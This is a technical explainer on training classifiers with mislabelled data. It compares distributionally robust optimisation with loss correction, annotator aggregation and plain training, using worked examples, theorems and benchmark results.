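# Distributionally robust training with noisy labels: choosing the radius and the reference distribution

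## Noisy labels and worst-case risk

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way to fit a model when the data represent the world only approximately. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, while robust training picks the model with the lowest worst-case average loss over a neighbourhood of distributions around the data. Researchers have applied this method to noisy labels, where some training examples are mislabelled, such as a photograph of a van labelled "car". The results depend on the centre and size of the neighbourhood and on how the labels went wrong.

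### Classifiers, losses and true labels

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each of $K$ classes. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how poorly that prediction fits the label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\ln f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gave to $y$. The loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 3.00 when it is 0.05, and it has no upper bound. A confident classifier therefore has a large loss on any label that contradicts it, whether or not the label is right.

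The number that matters in the end is the true risk, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the expected loss on new examples against the true label $Y$. Nobody can compute it, because the trainer has only $n$ inputs with recorded labels $\tilde y_i$. Empirical risk minimisation puts the average over those examples in its place and chooses the $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), \tilde y_i).$$

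Even with perfect labels, this average tends to understate the trained model's risk. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that the minimum risk on a random sample is, on average, no higher than the minimum risk on the true distribution, because the minimiser adapts to chance features of the sample. More data shrinks this error but does not remove the error caused by wrong labels, because as $n$ grows the average converges to the risk against the noisy label $\tilde Y$, not the risk against $Y$.

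### How labels go wrong

A transition matrix $T$ describes the damage. Its entry $T_{jk}$ is the probability that an example of true class $j$ enters the data set as class $k$. Here is an invented one for three kinds of vehicle:

| True class | Recorded "car" | Recorded "van" | Recorded "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Van | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Each row sums to one. If the three classes are equally common, the noise rate (the share of recorded labels that are wrong) is one third.

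Noise is class-conditional when one such matrix holds for every input, so that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. In the simplest case, symmetric noise, a label is wrong with probability $\tau$ and each wrong class is equally likely. The diagonal entries are then $1-\tau$ and all the others are $\tau/(K-1)$. With $\tau = 0.3$ and three classes, each row has one entry of 0.7 and two of 0.15. Papers differ in how they count the noise rate. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, distinguish two common recipes, one that replaces a selected label with a wrong one and one that redraws it from all the classes. A redrawn label is sometimes correct by chance, so with ten classes, redrawing 40% of the labels makes only about 36% of all labels wrong.

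Human labeling errors can depend on the individual image as well as its true class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of annotators who mistake a truck for an automobile because the image has a low resolution. A single transition matrix can express how often trucks are labeled as automobiles, but not how that rate varies with resolution. Instance-dependent noise models replace the matrix with a function $T(x)$, which can assign small error rates to a sharp photograph and large ones to a blurred one. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this model more realistic, but found that most algorithms ignored it because it is hard to work with.

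With a noise model in hand, Bayes's rule turns a recorded label into a statement about the true one:

$$P(Y = j \mid x, \tilde y) \;\propto\; P(Y = j \mid x)\; T_{j\tilde y}(x).$$

The left-hand side is the true-label posterior. If a photograph is so poor that the three vehicles are equally likely before anyone labels it, and an annotator then labels it "car", the posterior is the first column of the table, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The label raises the probability of a car from 1/3 to 0.7, which leaves a 30% chance that the vehicle is not a car.

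### Why flexible networks suffer

Label noise is usually said to hurt because a large neural network can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a plain multilayer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after corrupting some of the labels. As the network reproduced more of the wrong labels, its predictions on the training images carried more information about the recorded labels than the true classes alone could explain. This extra information stayed near zero on held-out images with freshly drawn noisy labels, so the network had memorised particular errors and learned nothing from them that carried over to new examples. When they replaced every label with an incorrect one, test accuracy dropped to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

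Networks are usually thought to learn the clean pattern first and the errors later, which motivates early stopping, or halting training before the network fits the errors. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that on arithmetic tasks, when every update used all the training examples, networks fitted the noisy labels faster than the clean ones from the start. Late memorisation is also not always harmful. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled images and 1,400 pictures of cars with random cat-or-dog labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs as they fitted the car labels. The larger, deeper ones did not, and reached their best test performance after they had fitted every random label. The same pattern appeared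 when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

The noise model matters when interpreting that result, because random labels have no pattern to learn. Under symmetric noise with $\tau = 0.3$ and three classes, a clear photograph of a van still gets the label "van" 70% of the time, so a classifier that matched the noisy label probabilities exactly would still choose "van". The harm comes from fitting the individual label errors in a finite sample. If annotators instead label vans photographed at dusk as cars 60% of the time, the wrong label is more probable, and a classifier that fits the noisy distribution perfectly gets every such van wrong. Early stopping has no obvious benefit against this kind of error, because the error is part of the pattern.

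### A neighbourhood of distributions

Robust training starts by admitting that the estimated label distribution may be off. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set out the general form. Pick a reference distribution $\hat P$, the best available estimate. Pick a distance $d$ between distributions and a radius $\varepsilon$. The ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ with $d(Q, \hat P) \le \varepsilon$, and the worst-case risk is the highest expected loss in it:

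$$\sup_{Q:\; d(Q,\hat P)\le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

The nominal risk is the expected loss under the reference distribution $\hat P$, and the best-case risk is the lowest expected loss over the set. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues interpret the radius as the largest estimation error the user wants protection against. At radius zero, the set contains only $\hat P$, and the problem reduces to ordinary training. If the radius is large enough, the set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, so the choice of $\hat P$ no longer matters.

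Which distributions count as close depends on $d$. On a finite set of labels three distances do most of the work, and the first is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The distance between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is 0.1.

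Kullback-Leibler divergence averages a log ratio,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \hat P) = \sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{\hat P_k},$$

and for the same pair it comes to about 0.046. It becomes infinite as soon as $Q$ gives any probability to a label to which $\hat P$ gives none. This matters a good deal for noisy labels. If the reference at some photograph is simply the recorded label, (1, 0, 0), then a Kullback-Leibler ball around it contains that one distribution and nothing else, however large the radius.

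The Wasserstein distance treats probability as a pile of earth and asks for the cheapest way to reshape it. A transport plan $\pi$ is a table in which $\pi_{jk}$ is the amount moved from label $j$ to label $k$; its row sums must equal $P$ and its column sums $Q$. With a price $c(j,k)$ per unit moved, the order-1 distance is

$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_\pi \sum_{j,k} c(j,k)\,\pi_{jk}.$$

Labels have no natural geometry, so a common choice, and the one that Guo, Yi and Wang (2024), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use in their theory, is a flat flip cost: zero for leaving a label alone, $\kappa$ for changing it into any other. The distance then collapses into something familiar. The amount that can stay put at label $k$ is at most $\min(P_k, Q_k)$, so at least $1 - \sum_k \min(P_k, Q_k)$ has to move. That quantity is exactly the total variation distance,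 and a plan that moves no more than this always exists. Each unit costs $\kappa$, hence

$$W_1(P,Q) = \kappa\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ therefore lets the worst case move a share $\varrho = \varepsilon/\kappa$ of the label probability. (For the distance of order $p$, the share is $(\varepsilon/\kappa)^p$.) Doubling both $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ leaves this share unchanged, so readers cannot judge how robust the training was from a paper that reports $\varepsilon$ without $\kappa$. A flat cost also treats relabeling a car as a truck the same as relabeling it as a van, which is unrealistic for human annotators.

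### One photograph, worked through

Return to the poor photograph with the label "car". The reference is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for car, van and truck. Suppose that the classifier predicts (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and that the worst case may move $\varrho = 0.1$. The cross-entropy losses for the three labels are 0.223, 1.897 and 2.996, so the nominal risk is

$$0.7(0.223) + 0.2(1.897) + 0.1(2.996) \approx 0.84.$$

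An adversary with a budget of 0.1 takes probability from the label with the lowest loss and gives it to the label with the highest. Kuhn and colleagues prove in their survey that this is the general rule for total variation balls; if the cheapest label runs out of probability, the adversary goes on to the next cheapest. Here the worst distribution is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the risk under it is

$$0.6(0.223) + 0.2(1.897) + 0.2(2.996) \approx 1.11.$$

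The increase is $\varrho$ times the gap between the highest and lowest losses, or $0.1 \times 2.773 \approx 0.28$. Moving the same 0.1 from truck to car instead gives the best-case risk, which is about 0.56.

In robust training, the gap term penalizes confident predictions, since a prediction that puts nearly everything on one label has a very wide gap. If the classifier could make any prediction for this photograph, the nominal risk would be lowest at the reference itself, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the worst-case risk would be lowest at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the most even distribution within the radius. If the reference is exactly right, the robust prediction has a risk of 0.840, about 0.04 higher than the nominal prediction's 0.802. If the truth is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the robust prediction has a risk of 0.950, about 0.05 lower than the nominal prediction's 0.996.

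Both predictions still give "car" the highest probability, however, so on this photograph alone robustness changes the confidence but not the decision. As the budget grows, the robust prediction flattens further, and once $\varrho$ reaches 0.37 it assigns a probability of one third to each class.

### What the worst case guarantees

The basic guarantee is simple. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution $P^*$, then

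$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[\ell] \;\le\; \sup_{Q:\; d(Q,\hat P)\le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell],$$

because the largest value over a set is at least the value at any one member. For the prediction (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), if the true probabilities were (0.65, 0.2, 0.15), the risk would be 0.97, safely under the bound of 1.11. If they were (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), a distance of 0.2 from the reference, the risk would be 1.39 and the bound would be worthless.

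The worst-case guarantee therefore depends on whether the ball contains the true distribution. When the data are clean samples, the reference distribution approaches the true one as the sample grows, and the radius can shrink towards zero. Label noise prevents this. If the ball is centred at the recorded label, (1, 0, 0), the posterior (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is 0.3 away however many photographs the data set holds. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) makes the general point that a ball around the noisy empirical distribution has to stay large, even with abundant data, to contain the noiseless one.

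The inequality gives an upper bound on the robust classifier's true risk, but it does not compare that risk with another classifier's. Plain training can still do better when the bound holds, as it did above when the reference distribution was correct.

### Reweighting examples, moving inputs, changing labels

So far, only the photograph's label has changed. Much of the literature on robust optimisation allows other changes, so two methods with the same name can defend against quite different errors.

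Some ambiguity sets, such as a Kullback-Leibler ball around the whole training set, only reweight the examples. A distribution in the ball can give a photograph ten times its original weight or almost none, but it can contain only the photograph-label pairs already in the training set. If a van appears in the data only with the label "car", no distribution in the ball gives it the correct label. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues for this reason that such sets leave out too many relevant distributions. Reweighting suits a different concern, that some kinds of example are rarer in the training data than they will be in use.

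Wasserstein sets can also move the inputs. A typical price for turning one example into another is

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x - x'\| + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}(y \ne y'),$$

where the first term charges for altering the photograph and the second for altering its label. Set $\kappa$ to infinity and the labels freeze, so that the adversary can only nudge pixels. That protects against small disturbances of the image, and it is closely related to adversarial training, which fits a model to deliberately perturbed inputs. It does nothing about a van labelled "car", except to surround it with slightly different vans labelled "car".

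Label noise calls for the opposite setting, with a prohibitive penalty for moving the input and a finite penalty $\kappa$ for changing the label. The adversary then changes labels while the inputs stay fixed, as in the worked example. It can have one budget for the whole data set, which it can concentrate where the loss increases most, or a separate ball at each input, which is how Guo and colleagues first pose their problem. An unrestricted total variation ball over whole examples allows all three changes at once, because every replacement of one example by another counts the same. Saying only that a method "uses a total variation ball" therefore doesn't specify what the method guards against.

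### Four views of what to do

Researchers disagree about whether to use an ambiguity set at all, and about whether to minimise the worst case or the best case over it. Some avoid needing a radius by estimating the transition matrix and correcting the loss for it, or argue that plain training already finds the right classifier if the noise is mild enough. Others keep the recorded labels as the reference distribution and minimise the worst-case loss over a ball around it, which is meant to be large enough to include the true distribution. Guo and colleagues first estimate the true-label posterior and centre the ball on that, so the radius has to cover only the estimation error. Others minimise the best-case loss, arguing that a label with a very high loss is often wrong and that worst-case training gives such labels more weight when they should get less.

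## Correcting for the noise or ignoring it, without a robustness radius

A trainer who knows how annotators make mistakes can adjust the training loss to cancel them, which is called loss correction.

### Forward and backward correction

Suppose that annotators sort photographs into cars and vans. They record 10% of the cars as vans and 30% of the vans as cars, whatever the photograph looks like. With cars in the first row, the transition matrix is

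$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, give two ways to use such a matrix when training a neural network. Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of $T$. Write $\ell_{\text{car}}$ and $\ell_{\text{van}}$ for the ordinary losses on the two labels. The corrected losses are then

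$$\text{recorded "car": } 1.17\,\ell_{\text{car}} - 0.17\,\ell_{\text{van}}, \qquad \text{recorded "van": } 1.5\,\ell_{\text{van}} - 0.5\,\ell_{\text{car}}.$$

A photograph that really shows a van gets the label "car" 30% of the time and "van" 70% of the time. Averaging the two corrected losses with these weights cancels the car terms and leaves exactly $\ell_{\text{van}}$. For a photograph of a car, the average is likewise $\ell_{\text{car}}$. Since this holds for every classifier at every input, the corrected training loss is an unbiased estimate of the true risk if the noise is class-conditional and the matrix is known and invertible.

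As a classifier becomes certain that a photograph recorded as "car" shows a car, $\ell_{\text{van}}$ grows towards infinity, and because it has a minus sign, the corrected loss falls towards minus infinity. A network that can memorise every recorded label can therefore lower its training loss without limit by doing so. *SIGUA* (2018) identifies these negative training losses as a cause of overfitting in flexible networks.

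Forward correction changes the prediction instead. It passes the classifier's probabilities through $T$ and scores the result against the recorded label:

$$-\ln \sum_j f_j(x)\, T_{j\tilde y}.$$

If the classifier is 99% sure of a car, the predicted chance that an annotator records "van" is $0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.7 = 0.106$. The loss on a recorded "van" is then 2.24 instead of 4.61, and it can never exceed 2.30, because the matrix allows for one car in ten being recorded as a van. The guarantee is weaker than for backward correction. Patrini and colleagues prove only that the best classifier is the same as under clean labels, and only for a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, trained on unlimited data with cross-entropy or a similar loss.

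With limited data, forward correction does not stop memorisation even when it uses the exact matrix. In *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied forward correction with the true matrix to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 80% of the training images wrong labels. Accuracy was 68.4% at the end of full training, against 72.0% with early stopping.

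### When the matrix is wrong

The transition matrix $T$ usually has to be estimated. If the estimate is $\hat T$, the average backward-corrected loss for each true class is $T\hat T^{-1}$ times the vector of clean losses, so $T\hat T^{-1}$ acts as a leftover transition matrix. Suppose the trainer believes annotators record 20% of vans as cars, but the real figure is 30%. The leftover row for vans is (0.14, 0.86), and training proceeds as if 14% of vans were cars. The error has grown from 10 points to 14, and it grows more when the rows of $\hat T$ are more alike, because the inverse then has larger entries.

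Overestimating the noise is worse for backward correction. With a believed rate of 40%, the row becomes (−0.2, 1.2), and even with unlimited data the loss on a photograph that clearly shows a van has no minimum. Forward correction cannot assign a negative probability, so it predicts "van" for the same photograph. Zhang and colleagues also bound how much an error in the matrix can change the odds between two candidate classes for a recorded label. If both matrix entries are within 20% of their true values, the odds change by a factor of at most 1.5, which can change the favored class only when the two are nearly tied.

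Patrini and colleagues estimate the matrix from the noisy data alone. They train a network on the recorded labels, find the image to which it gives the highest probability of being recorded as class $j$, and take its predicted label probabilities as row $j$. This is exact if the image certainly belongs to class $j$ and the network models the noisy labels perfectly. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100 by moving a share of the labels in each affected class to one similar class. The results are old, but they show clearly where correction matters (accuracy in percent, one run each):

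| Data and share of labels moved | No correction | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.0 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 57.6 | 84.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

At 20% noise, the correct label is still the most common one for every class, and correction adds at most a few points. At 60%, a wrong label is the most common, and correcting with the true matrix makes a very large difference, but the estimated matrix does not help on CIFAR-100. Patrini and colleagues suspect that this is because CIFAR-100 has few images per class, but the estimation procedure would fail at 60% with any amount of data. If 60% of beavers and only 40% of dolphins are labeled "dolphin", the image most likely to carry that label is a beaver, so the estimator uses the beaver row of the matrix for dolphins.

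Forward correction helped less with real noise. On Clothing1M, a million clothing images with labels of uneven quality, Patrini and colleagues calculated the matrix from images that had both a clean and a noisy label. The correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Using the clean labels as training data helped far more. Training on the 50,000 clean images alone reached 75.2%, and fine-tuning the corrected network on them reached 80.4%.

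### Several annotators and the true-label posterior

When several people label each photograph, their disagreements reveal who is unreliable. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, trace the standard method to Dawid and Skene in 1979. It gives each annotator $r$ a separate transition matrix $T^{(r)}$ and estimates all of them by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. One step takes the current matrices and the share $\nu_j$ of each class, and computes the probability of every possible true label:

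$$P(Y=j \mid \tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_R) \;\propto\; \nu_j \prod_{r=1}^{R} T^{(r)}_{j\tilde y_r}.$$

The other step treats those probabilities as fractional true labels and counts how often each annotator confused each pair of classes. A majority vote can supply the starting labels, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

Suppose cars and vans are equally common, two annotators are right 70% of the time, and a third is right 95% of the time. If the first two write "car" and the third writes "van", the probability of a van is about 0.78, so the majority is probably wrong. If the matrices and class shares are the true ones and annotators err independently, choosing the most probable label gives the lowest possible error rate. Independence is a strong assumption. If all the annotators mistake vans for cars at dusk, their agreement makes them look accurate.

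A simple majority vote is sometimes enough. Purificato and colleagues prove that when annotators on a two-class task share a single error rate below one half, majority voting matches the ideal rule if and only if each class's share of the data exceeds that error rate. If annotators are wrong 20% of the time, the rarer class must make up more than 20% of the data.

Choosing a single label throws away the remaining doubt. A posterior-weighted loss keeps it:

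$$\sum_j P(Y=j \mid x,\tilde y)\;\ell(f(x),j).$$

For the poor photograph recorded as "car", with posterior (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this loss is the nominal risk of 0.84, without an adversary or radius. If the posterior is exact, the average of this loss over inputs and recorded labels equals the true risk for any classifier and any kind of noise.

Bayes's rule needs $P(Y=j\mid x)$, which the classifier is supposed to learn. The classifier's current prediction can be used instead, and forward correction already does this implicitly. Zhang and colleagues note that each step of forward correction pushes the prediction towards the posterior that the prediction and the matrix together imply. But if the prediction is confident and wrong, the posterior will be too. Guo and colleagues object that these methods usually ignore errors in the estimated posterior, which can come from the prior or the noise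 model, so they add a radius.

### When ignoring the noise is safe

In the car-and-van example, the chance that a photograph gets the recorded label "car" is a straight-line function of the chance that it shows a car:

$$P(\tilde Y = \text{car}\mid x) = 0.3 + 0.6\,P(Y=\text{car}\mid x).$$

The noisy probability of "car" passes one half when the true probability is one third. A classifier that learns the noisy labels perfectly therefore fails to choose the more probable class only on photographs whose true probability of being a car lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, use the relation between noisy and true probabilities to correct this after training. They subtract 0.3 from the noisy probability of "car" and 0.1 from that of "van", then choose the class with the larger result.

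Under symmetric noise there is nothing to fix. Write $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the true class is $k$ and $\tilde p_k(x)$ for the probability that the recorded class is $k$. With noise rate $\tau$ and $K$ classes,

$$\tilde p_k(x) = (1-\tau)\,p_k(x) + \frac{\tau}{K-1}\bigl(1-p_k(x)\bigr) = \frac{\tau}{K-1} + \Bigl(1-\frac{K\tau}{K-1}\Bigr)p_k(x).$$

Every class gets the same constant and the same multiplier, which is positive when $\tau < (K-1)/K$. Below that rate, the noise preserves the order of the class probabilities at each input, so the most probable class stays the same. The limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Novello and Tonello conclude that cross-entropy is robust to symmetric noise, contrary to several earlier papers that had ruled this out because the loss itself is not symmetric.

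Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, show that noise preserves the most probable class for every possible set of true probabilities only if it is symmetric, though its rate may vary from one input to the next. If every photograph has only one possible true class, the noise only has to leave the correct label more likely than any other single label at each input. The three-vehicle matrix meets this weaker condition, with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 on the diagonal, but it can still change the most probable class of an ambiguous photograph. If the true probabilities are 0.48 for a car and 0.52 for a van, the recorded label is "car" with probability 0.44 and "van" with probability 0.41.

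They also trained a small network on MNIST with symmetric noise. It averaged 99.0% accuracy with clean labels, 96.6% with 70% of the labels wrong and 84.9% with 85% wrong. With 90% wrong, accuracy fell to 9.1%.

### How much the noisy labels reveal

To handle noise of any kind, Zhu and colleagues define the relative signal strength at an input:

$$S(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde p_i(x) - \tilde p_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x) - p_j(x)},$$

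where 0/0 counts as infinity. The fraction compares the lead of the top class over class $j$ in the noisy labels with its lead in the true ones. If a photograph certainly shows a van and annotators record it as car, van and truck with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the signal strength is 0.3. If the noise changes the top class, it is zero. For symmetric noise it is at least the multiplier in the formula above.

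Choose a threshold $s$, and let $\delta$ be the share of inputs whose signal strength is $s$ or less. Now train on $n$ noisy examples by minimising the number of errors against the recorded labels, with no allowance for noise. The main theorem bounds the excess risk, which is the classifier's true error rate minus the lowest achievable one. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its expected value is at most

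$$\delta + \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}},$$

where $V$ measures how flexible the set of available classifiers is. That set must include the best classifier for the noisy labels. The proof is short. Where the signal strength exceeds $s$, a wrong choice costs at most $1/s$ times as much under the true labels as under the noisy ones, and ordinary learning theory bounds the noisy cost. On the remaining inputs, the bound concedes every prediction.

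A second theorem shows that no method can do much better in the worst case. For any way of learning from the noisy data, some problem with the same $\delta$ and $s$ has an expected excess risk of at least about

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\delta + \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}.$$

The proof uses inputs that get the same recorded label whatever their true class, so their labels carry no information and a learner can only guess. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that, with two classes, plain training needs no more data under malicious label noise than under random noise, assuming that some available classifier would be perfect on clean labels.

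The lower bound is a strong argument for plain training when the learner knows nothing more about the noise, but a learner with the transition matrix does know more. When Patrini and colleagues moved 60% of the labels, the signal strength was zero on clear images of the affected classes, yet forward correction with the true matrix recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

### A simple classifier on features learned without labels

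Because of the term $V/n$, the theorem guarantees little for a large network trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues accept that such networks overfit noisy labels, and recommend two steps instead. The first is to obtain a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, without using the noisy labels. The second is to fit a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to those numbers and the recorded labels as if the labels were correct.

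They used DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, and tested the recipe on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain human labelling errors. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where 40% of the labels are wrong, the recipe reached 95.7% accuracy. They estimate that the errors changed the most probable class for no more than about 4% of images, which would explain why the noise reduced accuracy so little. On CIFAR-100N, the recipe reached 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best earlier method on the public leaderboard.

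Much of that lead comes from DINOv2. With features from an older network trained on ImageNet, the same recipe scored 85.3% on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, well below the 92.6% of DivideMix, a leaderboard method that separates probably clean labels from probably wrong ones. In a fairer comparison, where every method used DINOv2 features, the best of four noise-robust alternatives beat plain cross-entropy by about one point on those labels, and the other three did slightly worse. The features also have to stay frozen. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller DINOv2 model on the noisy labels, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 67.4%.

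Later work found that frozen features are not always enough. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) fitted logistic regression with default settings to 1,280 features of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Symmetric noise of 40% cut accuracy from 88.8% to 49.0%. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, raised accuracy to 85.9%, but they used 1,000 clean labels to choose its strength. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, had the full training set and tuned their classifier on noisy labels alone.

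*Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) presents the strongest challenge. It used DINOv2 features to classify skin images into eight diagnoses. At 40% symmetric noise, far below the limit of 87.5%, the balanced accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 62.2% to 40.9%, while the best noise-robust method reached 55.6%. Balanced accuracy gives every diagnosis equal weight, and the most common one here has 54 times as many images as the rarest. At that ratio, the noise puts about five images of the most common diagnosis into the rarest class for every correctly labeled image left there. This result is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the ordinary error rate, but rare classes contribute little to that rate and a doctor would care about them.

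The remedies can fail as well. Li and Wang moved 40% of the labels to similar diagnoses. Co-Teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other, then scored 35.1%, while a small network with plain cross-entropy scored 53.6%. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) generated wrong labels by degrading the inputs. It reports failures of Co-Teaching and DivideMix that did not occur when unreliable labellers produced noise at similar rates.

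### The objections to a radius

Someone who trusts an estimated matrix would see a radius as unnecessary caution. If the matrix is right, the corrected loss already leads to the right classifier, and guarding against other distributions makes the fit slightly worse, as it did by 0.04 for the poor photograph. If the matrix is wrong, the error has a particular direction, such as understating how often vans are recorded as cars. A few clean labels could correct that error, whereas a ball allows for errors in every direction.

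Advocates of ignoring the noise can object that a radius measures the wrong thing. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the true class probabilities are (0.05, 0.7, 0.25). The noisy distribution (0.25, 0.7, 0.05) is twice as far from them in total variation as (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), but it has higher signal strength. A ball large enough to cover harmless noise may therefore be much larger than the decision requires. Where the noise has changed the most probable class, their lower bound applies to robust training at every radius, because a radius contains no information about which class is correct.

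Both camps can also object that the radius is one more quantity to tune, usually without clean labels. This objection is weaker from those who ignore the noise, because their approach can need tuning too. Wang and Zhang's classifier lost more than 35 points when its regularisation was left at the default.

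## Minimising the worst case around the observed labels

Someone training a model without a transition matrix or clean labels may still have a rough idea of how far to trust the recorded labels. They can use it by keeping the recorded data as the reference distribution and penalising the worst-case distribution for every label it changes. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) develops this approach for a simple two-class model.

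### Robust logistic regression

The recorded label $\tilde y$ is $+1$ for a car and $-1$ for a van. Logistic regression gives each input $x$ a score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a vector of weights, and assigns the label $\tilde y$ probability $1/(1+e^{-\tilde y\, w\cdot x})$. The margin $m = \tilde y\, w\cdot x$ is positive when the classifier's prediction matches the recorded label, and large when the classifier also gives that label a high probability. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

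The reference distribution gives each of the $n$ recorded examples the same weight. Turning one example into another has the price introduced earlier for moving inputs and changing labels, written here for labels of $\pm1$:

$$\|x-x'\| + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,|y-y'|.$$

A flipped label still costs $\kappa$. A single budget $\varepsilon$ pays for every change to the data set, whether to inputs or to labels.

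The worst case over the ball has a simple form, even though the ball contains infinitely many distributions. Let $\gamma$ be the multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of distance (the paper writes it as $\lambda$). For each example, the adversary chooses the altered version with the highest penalised loss, which is the loss minus $\gamma$ times the distance moved. Moving the input raises the loss by at most $\|w\|_*$ per unit of distance, where the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $w\cdot v$ over vectors $v$ of length one. If $\gamma$ is smaller than $\|w\|_*$, the adversary can raise the penalised loss without limit by moving an input farther and farther. If $\gamma$ is at least $\|w\|_*$, moving the input never raises the penalised loss, so the adversary only has to choose whether to flip the label. Keeping the label gives a penalised loss of $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and flipping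 it gives $\ln(1+e^{m})-\gamma\kappa$.

The difference between the two logistic losses is exactly the margin:

$$\ln(1+e^{m})-\ln(1+e^{-m}) = \ln\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{-m}} = m.$$

Training therefore solves

$$\min_{w,\;\gamma\ge\|w\|_*}\;\; \gamma\varepsilon + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[\ln(1+e^{-m_i}) + \max(0,\; m_i-\gamma\kappa)\Bigr].$$

The problem is convex, so standard software can find its global minimum. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Li, Huang and So, 2019) presents a dedicated algorithm that ran up to 800 times faster than the standard solver.

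### The flip cost as trust in the labels

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret $\kappa$ as the trainer's trust in the labels. If it is infinite, flipping never pays, the last term vanishes and $\gamma$ falls to $\|w\|_*$. What remains is

$$\min_w\;\; \varepsilon\|w\|_* + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln(1+e^{-m_i}),$$

which is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The radius has become the strength of the penalty. Anyone who fits regularised logistic regression is thus already minimising a worst case, but one that treats every recorded label as correct. They consider that belief untenable in most applications and recommend a finite $\kappa$.

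Regularisation can still help with wrong labels when $\kappa$ is infinite. In a follow-up paper, *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) note that penalising the Euclidean norm or its square gives the same solutions if the strength of each penalty is suitably chosen. Therefore, at least in the two-class theory, the stronger regularisation that helped Wang and Zhang's classifier at 40% noise corresponds to a worst case in which no labels can change.

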